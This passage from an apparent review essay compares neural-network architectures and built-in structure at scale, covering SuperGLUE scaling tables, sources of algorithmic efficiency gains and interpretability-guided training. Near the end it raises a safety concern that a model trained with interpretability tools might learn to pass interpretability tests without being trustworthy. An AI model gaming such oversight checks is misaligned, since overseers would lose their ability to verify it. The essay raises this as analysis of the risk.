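The gate brought no measurable gain over QK-Norm alone. This does not contradict Qiu and colleagues, who found that the gate helped most when training at high learning rates and when handling prompts much longer than the training texts. Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate and texts of 1,024 tokens, so their experiment could not have shown either benefit. Their training runs were also shorter than the 100-billion-token runs in which the Canon layer's gain was too small to detect.

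The results at 3 billion weights are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the plain model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, the team trained the plain model only once at this size, so one unlucky run would make all seven changes look good. The ranking also changed a lot between sizes. The best combination at 3 billion weights had come seventh at 1.2 billion.

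### Rankings that change with size

Narang and colleagues tested every design at about the same size. Tay and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, trained more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The table gives SuperGLUE scores for five of their ten architectures. Models in the same row have roughly the same number of weights.

| Size (weights of the plain model) | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | Convolution instead of attention | Mixture of softmaxes | Performer |
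|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 57.9 | 48.8 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 51.1 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 79.7 | 52.4 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 81.4 | – |

The Evolved Transformer combines attention with convolutions in an arrangement found by an automated search. It leads slightly at the two smallest sizes and trails at the three largest. On a related set of tests, it leads only at the smallest size.

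Replacing attention with convolution fails more clearly. The gap to the plain transformer grows from under 6 points to more than 17, and the largest convolutional model does worse than the next largest. Convolution cannot look up distant words as attention can.

Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line for each architecture, relating loss to the logarithm of computation. The plain transformer had the steepest line, with loss falling by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 0.32 for convolution and 0.25 for Performer. They concluded that new inductive biases are risky at large scale, which might explain why most leading language models of the time used fairly plain designs.

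The slopes are weaker evidence than the scores. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes only how the model turns its final numbers into word probabilities, has a slope of 0.43 but a lower loss than the plain transformer at every size. A design with a high loss at small sizes has more room to improve, so it can have a steeper slope without ever overtaking the others. The fits also leave out the lowest loss any model could reach, which understates the slopes, especially those of the best designs.

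Two of the designs that scaled worst have since done well in other forms. Performer is a linear model, and Allen-Zhu's linear models, which add short convolutions and better memory rules, matched or beat plain transformers on standard benchmarks. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled its largest version badly. Inkling, Marin and DeepSeek's recent models all use mixtures of experts. A design can therefore scale poorly because of the particular version tested or the way it was enlarged.

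### How much architecture contributed to progress

Another way to judge architectural changes is to ask how much past progress they explain. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling by a factor of about 22,000. "Algorithms" here means everything except the amount of computation, including the choice of training text, the division of text into tokens, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the architecture.

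Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular changes. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative, adjusted the learning rate each time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
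| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes | Fixed wave-shaped codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an ungated activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and two of the six are not architectural. The gains also do not multiply. Based on the separate results, reverting the activation, normalisation, position codes and schedule together should have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but it made it only 1.33 times less efficient. When the move from LSTMs to transformers was included, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

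Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Removing one component from a finished design can therefore make that component seem more valuable than it is, as switching off Engram's tables did.

They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, to see whether any gain grew with scale.

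| Architecture | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with the four older components | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the usual improvements seem to help about equally at any size. If the difference of 0.004 is real, though, the modern transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.8 over a million-fold increase in computation, as much as the best single change gave in the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues consider the choice of training settings a larger source of error than the curve fitting, so the experiment is not precise enough to distinguish a difference this small from zero.

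The LSTM is the exception. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. If the exponents hold, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, that advantage is a factor of 352.

An LSTM, like a linear model, must rely on a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so the gain that grew with scale here probably came from removing a built-in restriction. Equivariant models of molecules show the opposite, since the models with more built-in structure had the steeper scaling law.

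The second gain that grew with scale came from changing how researchers divided a training budget between a larger model and more text. They had followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, but a 2022 study showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. This correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. With both gains, mixtures of experts and the smaller changes, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total factor of about 3,360. The two gains that grew with scale make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

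Their total of 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. Better training text and better tokenisers could explain some of the gap, and the 22,000 may itself be about ten times too high, according to a later analysis by Whitfill. The 3,360 is also sensitive to the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Raising or lowering that difference by a quarter moves the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

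Someone adding a discovered structure to a transformer can therefore realistically hope for a gain of 1.1 to 1.9 times, which may shrink when the structure is combined with other changes. The short convolutions, gates and lookup tables in earlier sections mostly fall in this range. Gundlach and colleagues add that a design could do worse at small scale but better at large scale, in which case small experiments would reject it.

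### Positions between the extremes

Few researchers now defend building in either as much knowledge as possible or none. One compromise is to treat structure as temporary. Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, used the original translation transformer as an example in a *Stanford CS25* lecture (2024). It has a separate encoder for the source text and decoder for the output, while most language models now use one network for both. The encoder–decoder design builds in more assumptions about the task, which Chung examines from the point of view of scaling.

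Lance Martin, who builds AI applications, quotes Chung's advice from such examples that designers should add the structure their current data and computation call for and remove it later, because "these shortcuts will bottleneck further improvement". The advice suits designs that start ahead and are later overtaken, and it lets a team with a small budget use built-in structure without expecting it to last.

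The difficulty is remembering to remove the built-in structure. In late 2024 Martin released a program that used language models to research a topic on the web. It always divided a report into sections and wrote them in parallel, and it avoided letting the models call other software because they did so unreliably at the time. Within months the models had improved and these restrictions were holding the program back. Martin rebuilt it around several cooperating agents but kept the parallel writing, so the sections still did not fit together. He did not remove the parallel writing until the third version.

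Removing structure from a network is harder than removing it from a program because it normally means training a new model. The team also has to know when the structure has stopped helping, which takes the same compute-heavy tests at several sizes that would have shown whether to build it in. One approach that takes less compute is to relax a constraint partway through training. D'Ascoli and colleagues did this by turning a convolutional network into a fully connected one, and the network improved.

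A second position is that scaling itself has a limit in some fields. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) point to the time a system waits to find out whether an answer was right, which they call the feedback information loop. In Go or school mathematics, a computer can check an answer in under a second, so a system can learn from millions of attempts. Checking a new chemical synthesis can take from an hour to several weeks. A million one-hour checks, done one after another, would take 114 years.

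Their argument can be put in one formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and there is time to check $M$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^M$$

With $p=1\%$ and 1,000 checks, success is almost certain. With 10 checks, the chance of success is under 10%, but raising $p$ to 10% increases it to 65%. When checks are scarce, success requires better guesses, and expert knowledge is one way to make them.

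The same formula also weakens the argument, because $M$ grows with the number of checks run in parallel. With a thousand parallel checks, 114 years becomes about six weeks. The hypothesis is most convincing where parallel checks are also expensive, as with physical experiments.

Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on 100 problems in writing fast code for graphics chips, where a check takes minutes. They gave language models hints in the order an expert would work, first to make the code compile, then run, then give correct results. The share of correct programs rose from 21% to 33% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2% to 12% for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. The share that ran faster than the standard version, the real goal, changed little.

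The best reply from Sutton's side is a control experiment. With a version of the same Qwen model trained on more code, the hints raised the share of correct programs only from 22% to 23%. The additional code had improved the original model about twice as much as the hints had. The hints were also instructions in a prompt, so the experiment does not show that built-in structure would help where feedback is slow.

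A third position is to use what researchers find inside models without building it into the architecture. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (McGrath, February 2026) rejects writing networks by hand or hard-wiring human ideas into them. It proposes monitoring what a model learns from each training example and choosing which of those things the model keeps.

A model trained on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the change in its weights into labelled parts, so a trainer could in principle keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate style. But deleting the pirate part from each update fails, because the model learns the style another way. Attention sinks can likewise form through different components when one is missing. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that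 redirect learning without working against it, and reports early success in reducing false statements.

McGrath argues that this is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson* because it uses more computation on a general learning method. The approach also avoids the main weakness of copying structure from a smaller model, since the interpretability tools would examine the model being trained. But McGrath accepts that these tools do not yet exist for complicated behaviour, and the essay does not compare the computation the approach needs with that of ordinary training.

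There is also a safety objection. Researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test of whether a finished model is trustworthy, but a model trained with the help of those tools might learn to pass the test without being trustworthy. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if the two sets don't miss the same problems.

### What decides a comparison in practice

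Built-in structure can reduce the number of examples a model needs, the computation it needs, or both, so its value depends on which is scarce. In the models of colliding objects, adding rotated copies of the training examples made up for a shortage of examples but not of computation. When computation is the limit, built-in structure has to make each training step more useful. Computation is usually the limit for language models, because training text is plentiful. Tay and colleagues add that many people never need a model with billions of weights, so a design that works well at small scale is good enough for them.

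As with equivariant networks, counting arithmetic operations can miss large differences in speed that depend on how well an architecture fits the hardware. In the experiments of Narang and colleagues, the mixture of softmaxes lowered the loss by about 1% but made each training step take 56% longer. Performer's computation should grow far more slowly with text length than the plain transformer's, yet at 738 million weights it trained only about 22% faster on the texts that Tay and colleagues used. The largest Evolved Transformer was less accurate than the plain transformer and ran at 0.8 steps a second, compared with 1.3 for the plain one.

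Part of this disadvantage comes from the software rather than the design. For example, a better implementation of Allen-Zhu's Canon layers removed most of the time they had added to each training step. Plain transformers have had years of such work, so a new structure may look worse than it would after the same optimization. But a team training a model this year still has to use the software available.

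Researchers comparing architectures must either train every design with the same settings or tune each one separately. Shared settings take less compute and avoid favouring a design through extra tuning, but engineers developed most of those settings for plain transformers. Zhao and colleagues used shared settings to test a version of hyper-connections, which give information several parallel routes between layers. It lost 2 points at 1.2 billion weights and failed to train at 3 billion. The design's inventors had reported gains in a far larger model, using a fuller version that Zhao and colleagues' shared code could not support.

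Tuning each architecture separately is fairer in principle, but the result depends on how much effort goes into each. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the plain transformer's 2.182. This suggests that poor tuning doesn't explain every failure, though the evidence comes from only one design.

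Gundlach and colleagues tuned each architecture at 11 sizes with eight learning rates, but they warn that LSTMs may still be at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. They also found it nearly impossible to train a transformer with plain gradient descent on batches of more than 128 examples, even though another group had found settings with which plain gradient descent nearly matched Adam.

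The choice of baseline matters even when every model is well tuned. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTMs fall further behind as compute budgets rise. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at about 2. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what the experts add to a transformer.
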